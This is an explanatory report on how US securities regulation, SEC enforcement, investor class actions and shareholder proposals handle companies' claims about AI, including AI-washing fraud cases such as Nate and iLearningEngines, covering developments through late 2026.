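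Cost would matter less for frontier AI developers than it did for climate disclosure, because they already test their models for dangerous abilities and would be reporting results they have. Ordinary companies would have more new work to do if they had to list and assess every AI tool they used. The banks' worry about security would also apply, because a detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed could help someone defeat them before the developer fixed the flaw.

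Without new legislation, an incident report modeled on the cybersecurity rule would be the easiest design to defend. The existing rule may already cover some AI incidents. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a cyber incident that a listed developer must report if it is material. Unauthorized damage by a model to its developer's own systems might also count, but damage only to a customer's systems probably would not. A new reporting item could fill that gap, but it would reveal nothing until something had gone wrong. If limited to material incidents, it would also leave out near misses and harm to outsiders that cost the company little, which may be the events that people studying AI risk most want to know about.

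Congress could remove that limit, as it did for mines in 2010. Mining companies must report serious safety violations whatever their effect on profits, and must file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an order to withdraw miners from imminent danger. Those duties have lasted, but they depend on federal inspectors to find the violations. A comparable AI statute would need either an inspector or a precise definition of a reportable incident, so that developers could not decide for themselves what counted. With such a definition, a statute requiring frontier developers to report specified facts would fully answer the authority objection and mostly answer the free-speech objection. The public would also learn more from it than from any rule the SEC could safely adopt alone.

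States can require disclosure on their own. California has passed two climate laws that cover many large companies doing business there, whether or not they are listed. One requires emissions reports, first due by August 10, 2026, and the other requires reports on climate-related financial risk. Debevoise notes that five other states are considering laws similar to the first. Business groups sued, arguing that the California laws compel speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November a federal appeals court let the state collect figures for companies' own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions or financial risk. Courts may likewise allow some state AI disclosure requirements and block others. A 2025 California law already makes large frontier developers report critical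 safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. Those reports are confidential, and the law gives the public only an anonymized yearly summary, so investors learn less about a particular developer than they could from a Form 8-K.

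## The SEC after Gensler, 2025 and 2026

After Gary Gensler left in January 2025, the SEC kept bringing AI-washing cases but wrote no new rules on AI. Mark Uyeda, a Republican commissioner, ran the agency until Paul Atkins became chair that April. Under Uyeda and Atkins, the SEC dropped the AI rule Gensler had proposed, stopped defending his climate rule and began to reduce what companies must report in general. It has also filed far fewer cases.

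### A new unit for technology fraud

On February 20, 2025, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists. Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement results and priorities fiscal year 2025* lists blockchain technology, AI, hacked accounts and cybersecurity among the unit's subjects.

The first of the Unit's published priorities is fraud committed using AI, such as cloning a celebrity's voice to deceive people. This differs from AI washing, which is deceiving people about AI, for example by claiming to have an algorithm that doesn't exist. The SEC says it is pursuing both. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that David Woodcock, the enforcement director since May 2026, has lawyers looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that fail to disclose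 their use of AI properly.

### The case against Nate's founder

Nate was a private start-up that promised its shopping app would complete purchases on other companies' websites. On April 9, 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million with false claims about the company's AI. These were the first AI-washing charges under the new administration, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025).

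Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) sets out the allegations. Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases "without human intervention" and succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. The true automation rate was "effectively zero". Contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand, and a second center in Romania later helped. Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, and had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. When the workers could not keep up, he had his engineers build simple bots of the kind he had mocked competitors for using. After a news article questioned Nate's AI in June 2022, he said that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases".

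The SEC alleges that Saniger knew the truth and hid it, whereas it charged no executive in the Presto case, which also involved human work sold as automation. Its civil complaint against Saniger cites Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 and seeks the return of the money, a fine and a ban on running public companies. The indictment charges him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, and the court scheduled a conference for November 5. The civil case moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve him with papers in Spain. Neither case appears to have ended by early December.

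Quinn Emanuel thinks the Nate case could be the first real courtroom test of AI-washing charges, since earlier ones mostly settled. A trial could help show whether investors care how a product works when customers still get what they ordered. Investors have good reason to care, because a business that pays a person to process each order costs far more to expand than one that runs on software. But a verdict on an automation rate near zero would be little help in judging a company whose AI does half the work, or whose safety tests give mixed results.

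The case is also weak evidence of what Atkins's SEC chooses to investigate. The agency filed it less than three months after Gensler left and before Atkins arrived, so the investigation very likely began under Gensler.

### Other cases since February 2025

An older case, involving the advertising-technology company Kubient, ended during this period. Kubient had told buyers in its initial public offering that its AI software prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged in September 2024 that the company had no data behind its claims about the software. Prosecutors announced in March 2025 that Kubient's former chief executive, who had pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The authorities described the case mainly as accounting fraud, but Kubient also allegedly made up a test of its model and used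 it to sell shares, which is the closest any AI case so far has come to a developer inventing a safety result.

The newer cases mostly concern ordinary frauds with AI in the sales pitch:

- In April 2025 the SEC sued Ramil Palafox over a $198 million crypto and currency scheme with a supposed AI trading platform. He pleaded guilty to criminal charges that September.
- In May 2026 it sued a Texas man who had raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to trade with his own AI bots. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says he allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on himself and used about $5.5 million to pay earlier investors.
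- The SEC has also sued two shell entities over a fake AI platform for trading crypto, as Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reported in October. People running the scheme allegedly posed on WhatsApp as advisers from well-known financial firms and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors.

The largest collapse of a listed company in this group led to criminal charges over alleged fake revenue, not AI claims. iLearningEngines (Nasdaq: AILE) sold what it called an AI platform for workplace training. In April 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged its former chief executive and former finance chief with fraud. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors allege that sham customers accounted for at least 90 percent of the $421 million in revenue the company reported for 2023, and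 that investors' money went to those customers and came back as sales. Prosecutors still presented the case as one about the AI boom, announcing that "the truly artificial part of the defendants' story was iLearning's customers and revenues".

These cases protect people from fraud, but they reveal almost nothing about AI, because a fake trading bot has no abilities or dangers to describe. To learn about real systems from enforcement, outsiders need more cases like Presto's, in which investigators examined a working product and explained what it could not do.

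### The advisory committee's proposal and Atkins's answer

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to speak for investors, wanted companies to say more about AI as a matter of routine. On December 4, 2025, it recommended that the SEC have them do three things:

- define what they mean by AI
- disclose how their boards oversee it
- report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers, where those effects are material

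The committee called current disclosure uneven and said that clearer information would help investors make informed decisions, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). If one bank counts only chatbots as AI and another includes the statistical models it has used for decades, an investor can't tell which depends more on the new technology. Official vocabulary has since become more confusing. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. A company that warns investors about superintelligence could now mean either those systems or AI in general.

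The SEC must respond publicly to the committee's recommendations but does not have to adopt them. Atkins opposed new AI requirements from the start, and he explained why at greater length at a meeting of financial regulators in March 2026. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) argued that the SEC's duty to protect investors is the same whatever the technology, and that companies should decide what to say about AI by applying the usual materiality test. He warned that if each new technology adds items to a form, the resulting mass of information "can do more to obscure than to illuminate".

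This objection is valid for some of the committee's proposal. The duty to describe board oversight would apply even where AI was not material, like the board requirement in the climate rule, and companies could satisfy it with a standard paragraph about a committee that meets every quarter. The objection is weak against the definition requirement, which a company might meet in two sentences. SEC staff already request definitions in individual letters, as they did from Phunware, so a general requirement would mostly spare them from asking one company at a time. The third part covers only material effects, and much of it would just gather in one place what existing rules already require companies to disclose.

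None of the three parts would have required a company to report how it tests models for dangerous abilities or what went wrong when it used the models. The committee was concerned with AI's effect on companies in general, so even full adoption would have given the public little information about frontier models.

### What the deregulatory program changes

The SEC is meanwhile reconsidering the general rules that produce most of what companies now say about AI.

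| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gensler's proposal on predictive data analytics | Withdrawn in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals |
| The advisory committee's AI disclosures | Not adopted |
| Revision of Regulation S-K | Review under way; changes to executive pay disclosure proposed; existing requirements still apply |
| Optional half-yearly reports in place of quarterly ones | Proposed but not final |
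| Mandatory arbitration of shareholder claims | Permitted by SEC policy since September 2025 |

The public lost little information when the SEC withdrew its predictive data analytics proposal. The SEC said it would issue a new proposal if it later decided to act on the subject.

The review of Regulation S-K matters more because it covers the items on risk factors, legal proceedings and known trends. Cutting these requirements would not necessarily reduce useful information about AI, since specific warnings would be easier to find if companies could drop those that apply to everyone. But the SEC's 2020 amendments had a similar aim, and companies still added generic AI warnings, partly for fear of lawsuits. People who study AI would lose more if the SEC cut the annual item on cybersecurity, another candidate for trimming. It is the nearest existing model for a requirement to explain how a company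 manages AI risk and who is responsible.

Half-yearly reporting would delay some news, because Form 8-K has no item for AI incidents and the quarterly report is often the earliest filing in which a company must mention one. A company that faces a material new AI lawsuit in February now normally reports it in May, but with half-yearly reports it could wait until August. Companies could still choose to report quarterly.

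### Arbitration in place of lawsuits

The arbitration policy of September 17, 2025, could do the most to reduce public information, because it affects what happens after a company has misled its investors. A company going public usually asks the SEC to make its registration statement effective sooner. For decades, SEC staff resisted these requests if the company's charter or bylaws required shareholders to arbitrate their claims privately instead of going to court. In 2012 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, dropped such a clause from its offering after the SEC objected. Under the new policy, such a clause no longer affects the SEC's decision, and staff check only that the company has disclosed it adequately.

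The SEC based the change on the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes most arbitration agreements enforceable. In the 1980s the Supreme Court had already allowed brokers to enforce such agreements against customers in securities disputes. Atkins said it was not the SEC's role to judge whether mandatory arbitration is good for a company or its shareholders. Supporters expect the change to reduce the cost of weak class actions and so encourage more companies to go public. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democratic commissioner at the time, dissented, objecting that arbitration is private and that shareholders with small losses could not afford to bring claims alone. Gibson Dunn reports that she left the SEC in January 2026.

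Arbitration would keep private much of the evidence that class actions now make public. In the Boeing litigation, a judge reviewed hundreds of statements about safety and explained in a public opinion which ones could have misled investors. An arbitrator's reasons usually stay private and don't bind anyone outside the case. If an AI developer had a mandatory arbitration clause, shareholders might win compensation for a false safety claim without the public learning what the developer knew.

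State law limits the policy's reach. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, changed its corporate law in 2025 in a way that many lawyers read as barring these clauses, though companies can incorporate elsewhere. The clauses also bind only shareholders, so the SEC and prosecutors can still bring cases. If the clauses reduce private suits, how much of the lost information these authorities replace will depend on how many cases they bring.

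### Fewer cases, and a preference for fraud

In fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions, 40 percent fewer than two years earlier. WilmerHale compares the results:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion (adjusted: $2.7 billion) | $1.1 billion |
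| Civil penalties within that total | $2.1 billion | $7.2 billion (adjusted: $1.3 billion) | $343 million |
| Money returned to harmed investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The unadjusted monetary total for 2025 is misleading because most of it came from judgments over one old Ponzi scheme run by Stanford International Bank. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that cases most recently fell by 22 percent. That matches the drop from 303 to 235 in standalone actions, which exclude follow-on proceedings and cases over late filings. The total number of actions fell by 24 percent.

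SEC leaders say case counts are a poor measure of success. In a statement carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency said it had turned from Gensler's novel legal theories to fraud, and that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. If this explanation is right, the number of substantial fraud cases should rise in 2027. Gibson Dunn saw early signs of a recovery, as the SEC brought more new cases in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. But Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division has lost hundreds of employees in two years, which will make a large increase difficult.

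The SEC expects its own AI to make up some of the difference. Atkins said that an internal task force, set up in August 2025, was developing tools to review filings faster and detect possible fraud. He added that an algorithm's finding could not be the sole basis for a case. Such tools might detect that a firm's advertisements contradict its filings, as Delphia's did, but they could not detect a bad test result that a developer had left out of every public document.

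The agency now charges individuals more often. Davis Polk reports that people were defendants in about nine-tenths of the standalone cases filed under Uyeda and Atkins in fiscal 2025, compared with two-thirds for that year as a whole. This answers a common complaint about the Boeing and BP settlements, whose cost fell mainly on shareholders. Charging individuals may not produce large penalties, however. In May 2026 a trust belonging to Elon Musk agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a case over his late disclosure of a stake in Twitter. The SEC had alleged that the delay saved him at least $150 million.

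Enforcement officials also rank other violations below fraud. Margaret Ryan, who directed enforcement until March 2026, said that breaches of the rules on reporting and internal controls were "not necessarily" on a par with it. Her temporary successor said the division was not looking for companies that make an honest mistake, fix it and help the investors they harmed. Under that approach, the SEC might not bring the Presto case today, because the SEC did not allege scienter and Presto corrected its filings. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the 2025 results included no cases over cybersecurity disclosure, which are the closest existing equivalent to a case over an undisclosed AI incident.

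Non-fraud enforcement has continued. In fiscal 2026 the SEC conducted two sweeps of investment advisers that had allegedly filed misleading versions of Form ADV, which includes the type of brochure Delphia had to correct. In May it fined a shoe retailer $148,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. The rule against such waivers also matters for AI, because employees may be the only people able to tell the SEC that a developer's filings are wrong.

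Settlements became harder to interpret in May 2026, when the SEC rescinded a policy dating from 1972 that required anyone who settled to agree not to deny its allegations in public. The SEC also said it would not enforce such promises in existing settlements. Presto or Delphia could now publicly deny the SEC's account of its AI, and no court has ruled on the facts in either case.

### Woodcock's warning to AI companies

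On October 30, 2026, Woodcock told Reuters that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said the agency did not want to stand in the way of innovation, but that companies must give investors the full picture of potential risks. If they do not, he said, "enforcement will be present". *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) also reported a fall in technology shares that week and fears of an AI bubble fed by "circular deals". In a typical circular deal, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products, making demand look stronger than it is.

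Neither Woodcock nor Reuters named a company, a filing or a deal under review. An examination of disclosures can end without a formal investigation, and most investigations that end without charges never become public. The reported concerns were also financial, so the SEC would be more likely to check whether a backer's sales depend on its own investments than whether a developer described its safety tests honestly. Still, the SEC's earlier AI cases involved firms too small to matter much to the wider market, and this is the clearest public sign that it is looking at larger ones.

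### Whether fraud enforcement is enough

Atkins's approach has worked reasonably well against lies. Prosecutors and the SEC needed no definition of AI to charge Saniger, and rules against false statements will not go out of date when the technology changes. The Justice Department also sees these cases as helping the industry because, as Debevoise explains, it believes fraud undermines public trust in new technologies and holds back innovation. More detailed rules might only add boilerplate, as Britain's yearly risk reports suggest.

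The advisory committee was worried that investors could not compare companies' AI disclosures, a problem that fraud cases do not address. One company may describe its AI in detail while another hardly mentions it, and both can be truthful. Fraud law rarely applies to the second company's silence, and since *Macquarie* acting against such silence has been mostly up to the SEC.

Atkins says that existing principles already require companies to disclose whatever is material about AI. But a company that ignores those principles without lying commits a reporting violation, which his enforcement officials treat as less serious than fraud. The SEC has not brought a prominent action against a company for saying too little about AI, which weakens his case against new rules.

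Alvarez & Marsal's *Securities Enforcement in Transition*, a summary of a 2026 conference, reports that state regulators, foreign authorities and private plaintiffs are increasingly filling the gap left by the SEC, although the arbitration policy could keep some private claims out of court.

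## Investor lawsuits over AI claims, 2024 to 2026

Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, while the SEC brought fewer cases. That count comes from *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a report that the consulting firm Cornerstone Research compiles with Stanford Law School's Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
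|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related class actions | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Cornerstone calls a suit AI-related if the company develops AI models, makes products used in AI infrastructure, or uses AI in its business, and the allegations also concern AI or the risks of using it. This definition covers suits about self-driving cars, as well as data-center disputes in which nobody questions what a model can do. Of the 15 suits filed in early 2026, seven concerned the development of AI and five concerned data centers.

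Other counts differ slightly but show the same rise. *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026* (2026), from the consulting firm NERA, reports 17 suits for 2025 and 18 for the first half of 2026. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026) found 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, compared with Cornerstone's 57. They excluded suits with no specific allegation about AI, including one against SoundHound AI. Some cases are borderline, such as a suit against Commvault, a data protection company, that combined claims about AI hype with ordinary complaints about the business (The D&O Diary, 2026).

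AI suits were 13 percent of the class actions in Cornerstone's main count for early 2026, but they accounted for 73 percent of the market value that the sued companies lost when the alleged truth came out. Most of that loss came from a few very large companies. The figure includes the whole fall in share value that day, whatever the cause, so it is not an estimate of damages.

### From a price drop to a settlement

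A class action usually begins with a fall in the share price. Across all such suits filed in early 2026, not only those about AI, the typical fall was 23 percent, according to Cornerstone. Law firms look for shareholders who lost money, and one firm files a short first complaint. Other shareholders then have 60 days from a published notice to apply to lead the case. The judge normally picks the applicant with the largest loss, often a pension fund, whose lawyers write a much longer complaint. It sets out a "class period", which runs from the first allegedly false statement to the day investors learned the truth.

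The company then asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, those facts must support an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors generally have to meet that standard before they can see any of the company's internal documents.

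Many cases end at the motion to dismiss. According to NERA figures reported by The D&O Diary (2026), judges grant 62 percent of the motions to dismiss that they rule on and deny the rest at least in part. AI suits do not seem to do better. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of the first nine AI rulings, from 2023 to mid-2025, in which the company won at least a partial dismissal every time. However, a partial dismissal lets the rest of the case continue.

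If any claims survive, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The investors must also persuade the judge to certify a class, which requires a method of calculating damages that works for every member. The investors suing Boeing over the 2024 panel blowout failed at this step in July 2026. Most certified cases settle, and the judge must approve the terms. Trials are rare. There were three in the first half of 2026, making it the first year since 2009 with more than one. In one, a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

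AI settlements have mostly been small. Shah and colleagues counted eight through the end of January 2026, with a median of about $4.1 million, while NERA puts the median for all securities class actions in the first half of 2026 at $18 million. The average AI settlement was about $33 million because one company, TuSimple, paid $189 million. The other seven averaged less than $11 million.

### Apple's delayed Siri features

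In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would understand what was on a user's screen and use personal information stored on the phone. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) notes that Apple promoted these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that year. In March 2025 Apple delayed the features indefinitely. An analyst at Morgan Stanley warned that fewer people would upgrade their phones, and Apple's shares fell.

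South Korea's National Pension Service leads the investors' suit against Apple. Its law firm, Kessler Topaz, summarizes the 215-page complaint in *Apple, Inc*. The investors allege that Apple barely had a working prototype when it announced the features, and that it demonstrated them with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case in February 2026. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

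A release date is a prediction, so the safe harbor may protect it, but viewers may take a demonstration as evidence that the product already works. The investors' best argument is therefore about what Apple had built by June 2024, not when it expected to finish. They still have to show that the executives they sued knew how little existed, or were reckless about it.

A settlement would be hard to interpret because the suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it was obeying a court order on its App Store, and a single payment could cover both claims. In a separate case, a judge approved a $250 million settlement for iPhone owners in July, worth up to $95 a device (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). That case concerned what phone buyers were led to expect, and the customers did not have to prove securities fraud.

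### Using AI and profiting from it

GigaCloud runs an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods. Investors sued the company and the underwriter of its public offering over statements about activity on the marketplace and about its use of AI. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the marketplace claims but let the AI claims proceed, Mondaq reports. AI was not GigaCloud's main product, so a company can face trial over how it describes its use of AI even if it only uses AI to help run its business.

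GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, had the AI features it advertised. Its shares fell about 21 percent in a day in March 2024, when it forecast lower revenue than expected. Investors sued, arguing that the company had overstated customer demand for the features and could not make much money from them. The court dismissed the case, and final judgment followed in January 2026. Wiley's *AI Washing* (2026), a law firm article, infers from the ruling that general statements about the "availability" of AI features are hard to challenge when they are technically accurate. Such a statement could still be a half-truth, but to show that, investors would need specific facts about what the company knew about demand when it made the statement.

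Rebranding is also hard to challenge in court. Investors in Innodata alleged that the company had repeatedly renamed itself without changing its business, and that its recent turn to AI was another such rebranding. A New Jersey judge dismissed the complaint but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*.

Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that AI suits proceed only when investors identify both a checkable statement about present conditions and internal facts that contradicted it when it was made. The writers work at WilmerHale, a firm that defends companies, but the GigaCloud and GitLab cases fit their description well.

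### Self-driving cars

The cases closest to the older ones over mines and aircraft involve vehicles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, one hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars that month. GM's investors challenged statements that Cruise's cars were "safer than human drivers" and "driverless". Shah and colleagues report that the court dismissed some of the claims as puffery but let investors pursue claims that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars needed. Hidden human labor was also the problem at Presto and Nate. In a car, it matters for safety as well as cost, because a vehicle that needs remote help may be in danger if that help is slow.

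Investors lost *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in which they alleged that the company had misled them about the timing, safety and abilities of its self-driving technology. According to the Daily Journal, the court found that many of the statements were forward-looking, were puffery or came with adequate warnings. Executives are in a stronger legal position when they say a car will soon drive itself than when they say it already does, even if investors react to both claims in the same way.

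TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, settled an investor lawsuit before trial for $189 million, more than two-thirds of the total from the eight AI settlements. One of its trucks had swerved into a highway barrier in Arizona in April 2022. Investors sued that August, alleging that TuSimple had overstated its commitment to safety and rushed its testing to beat competitors. The settlement does not establish that the company's statements were false, but it shows that a suit about AI safety can be worth far more than the usual suit about AI hype.

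### Undisclosed flaws

Some investor lawsuits concern what a company left out of its disclosures. Upstart used an AI model to decide who should get a loan and at what interest rate. Its investors alleged that the model mispriced loans because it could not adjust to rapidly rising interest rates. Buyers would not take all the loans, and Upstart had to intervene manually and fund some itself. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of the case proceed. The alleged harm was financial, but the dispute concerned a technical limit on how a model performs when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

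In a 2025 suit, investors in The Trade Desk, an advertising company, alleged that it kept describing AI risks in generic terms after customers had been slow to adopt its new AI platform. Whether such a warning misleads depends partly on how common the problem is. In May 2026 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of an investor suit alleging that the clothing retailer Gap had warned it might misjudge demand when it already had. The court distinguished such "ubiquitous risks in the industry" from more specific events. By that reasoning, a software company that warns of AI errors probably doesn't have to mention every error it has made. But if its AI has already exposed customers' records, warning that this "could" happen is much riskier legally, as Google's 2021 case suggests.

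### What the companies allegedly misstated

Of the 51 suits Shah and colleagues examined, 33 alleged AI washing, 18 alleged that a company hid risks or limits of its AI, and six concerned an AI system that failed. Some suits fell into more than one group. The researchers did not separately count suits about revenue, demand or safety, but individual cases show the range of subjects.

| Company | Disputed subject | What was allegedly misstated | Outcome |
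|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Readiness of new Siri features | Capability | Motion to dismiss pending |
| GigaCloud | Its use of AI | Capability | AI claims allowed |
| Upstart | How its model handled rising rates | Capability | Partly allowed |
| GitLab | Customers' appetite for AI features | Demand | Dismissed |
| Reddit | Traffic lost to Google's AI summaries | Demand | Filed in June 2025 |
| General Motors | Human oversight of Cruise cars | Capability and safety | Partly allowed |
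| Tesla | Timing and safety of self-driving | Capability and safety | Dismissed |
| TuSimple | Testing of self-driving trucks | Safety | Settled for $189 million |

At least four of the 51 suits concerned physical safety, including those against the three vehicle companies and one against Evolv over an AI security scanner that failed to detect certain weapons. Cornerstone counted no suits about self-driving vehicles in the first half of 2026, even as the total rose. None of the cases these reviews describe concerned a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Most of the growth in lawsuits has come from disputes about money, so the rising totals are a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become.

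### What becomes public

Outsiders learn the most from the long complaint and the judge's rulings. Lawyers interview former employees and quote them, often without names, on how a product worked. These accounts can be detailed, but they come from one side. Some witnesses left before the events in question or never dealt with the executives, and judges discount those who were in no position to know.

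Internal documents are better evidence, but the investors' lawyers get them only if the case survives a motion to dismiss. A confidentiality order usually stops the lawyers from publishing what they find. Some documents become public later as exhibits, when the parties argue over class certification or prepare for trial. A settlement normally ends these disclosures. Its terms are public, but the company typically admits nothing and the unfiled documents stay private. The public can therefore learn less about an AI system from a suit that pays investors well than from one that they lose at trial.

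### Are the suits opportunistic?

The complaint that lawyers in "event-driven" suits start from a price drop and look for the fraud later extends to AI cases. Four law firms filed 12 of the 15 AI suits in early 2026. Tempus, a medical AI company, lost about 19 percent of its market value on May 28, 2025, after the short seller Spruce Point published a critical report. Investors sued on June 12. In October the lead plaintiff dropped the case because it lacked enough information to meet the pleading standard, according to Wiley.

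Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so they profit when their own reports frighten investors. The suit against Oddity, a beauty company, draws on a short seller's report that described the company's AI as no more than a basic questionnaire. The motion to dismiss was awaiting a decision, according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026). In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, a prominent short seller, of securities fraud for trading against the positions he recommended in public. But short sellers also have reason to investigate claims that other investors take on trust.

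The small settlements look like payments to end meritless suits, which supports the critics. They could equally be small because the companies were small and had little money, and eight cases are too few to tell. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn nothing when a case is dismissed, so they have some reason to avoid hopeless ones. Former SEC officials have also defended private suits as a necessary supplement to the agency's work, an argument that is stronger when the agency brings fewer cases.

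A dismissal does not prove that a company told the truth, either. In March 2026 a Maryland judge dismissed a suit accusing the leaders of a bankrupt AI company of inventing revenue through circular transactions with a business partner. The judge found that the investors had not shown the transactions were improper (Ruscoe, 2026, *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake 'Fake Revenue' Suit*). The description fits iLearningEngines, whose former chief executive and finance chief were charged the next month over alleged sham customers. Prosecutors can subpoena bank records before they file charges, but investors have to get past a motion to dismiss before they can demand such records.

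## What shareholders have asked boards to disclose, 2023 to 2026

Shareholders can also ask a company for information without suing it. Since 2023, unions, religious orders, pension funds and conservative groups have put dozens of proposals about AI to a vote at American companies, mostly at the largest technology firms. None appears to have won a majority.

### How a shareholder proposal works

Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement explaining what they will vote on. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder include a proposal of up to 500 words at the company's expense. The minimum holding is $2,000 worth of shares for someone who has held them for three years and $25,000 for someone who has held them for one.

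Most proposals are requests, because state law lets the board run the company. A company usually has a legal ground for leaving a proposal out of its proxy statement if the proposal would order it to publish a report. The vote on a request is advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority, although its members may then lose support when they stand for re-election.

The rule gives companies 13 grounds for excluding a proposal, according to Holland & Knight (2026). One covers "ordinary business", meaning everyday management decisions. Another covers requests that the company has already substantially met. Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter saying that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded it. These letters were not binding, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2026)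 they played a key part in determining which proposals reached a vote.

Apple and Disney both asked the SEC staff in 2024 for no-action letters so they could keep a shareholder proposal about AI off their ballots. The staff refused, finding that the subject went beyond ordinary business.

### The proposals and the votes

*Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) covers 23 AI proposals filed between January 2023 and June 2024. In nearly all of them, shareholders requested a report, for example on misinformation, human rights or the company's ethical guidelines. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, filed the most proposals in 2024, and its request at Netflix came closest to a majority. Netflix's board called the request "too vague" and said that a report could reveal "competitively harmful information", according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder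 proposals highlight AI fears* (2024).

The table lists the main votes. The Apple and Netflix results come from Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024), and the Amazon results from Glass Lewis's *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Most Microsoft results come from the company's filings. The last column shows the estimated result without the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold shares that carry ten votes each.

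| Company and year | Lead proponent | Request | In favor | Without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | 21.2% | |
| Apple, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% | |
| Netflix, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 43.3% | |
| Microsoft, 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on risks of using outside data to train AI | 36.2% | |
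| Microsoft, 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | 18.7% | |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Group of about 60 shareholders | Report on preventing human rights abuses by customers who use its AI and cloud services | 26.3% | |
| Amazon, 2025 | Climate-focused investors | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | |
| Amazon, 2026 | Climate-focused investors | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% | |
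| Meta, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on risks of using outside data to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on risks of using outside data to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | United Church of Canada's pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

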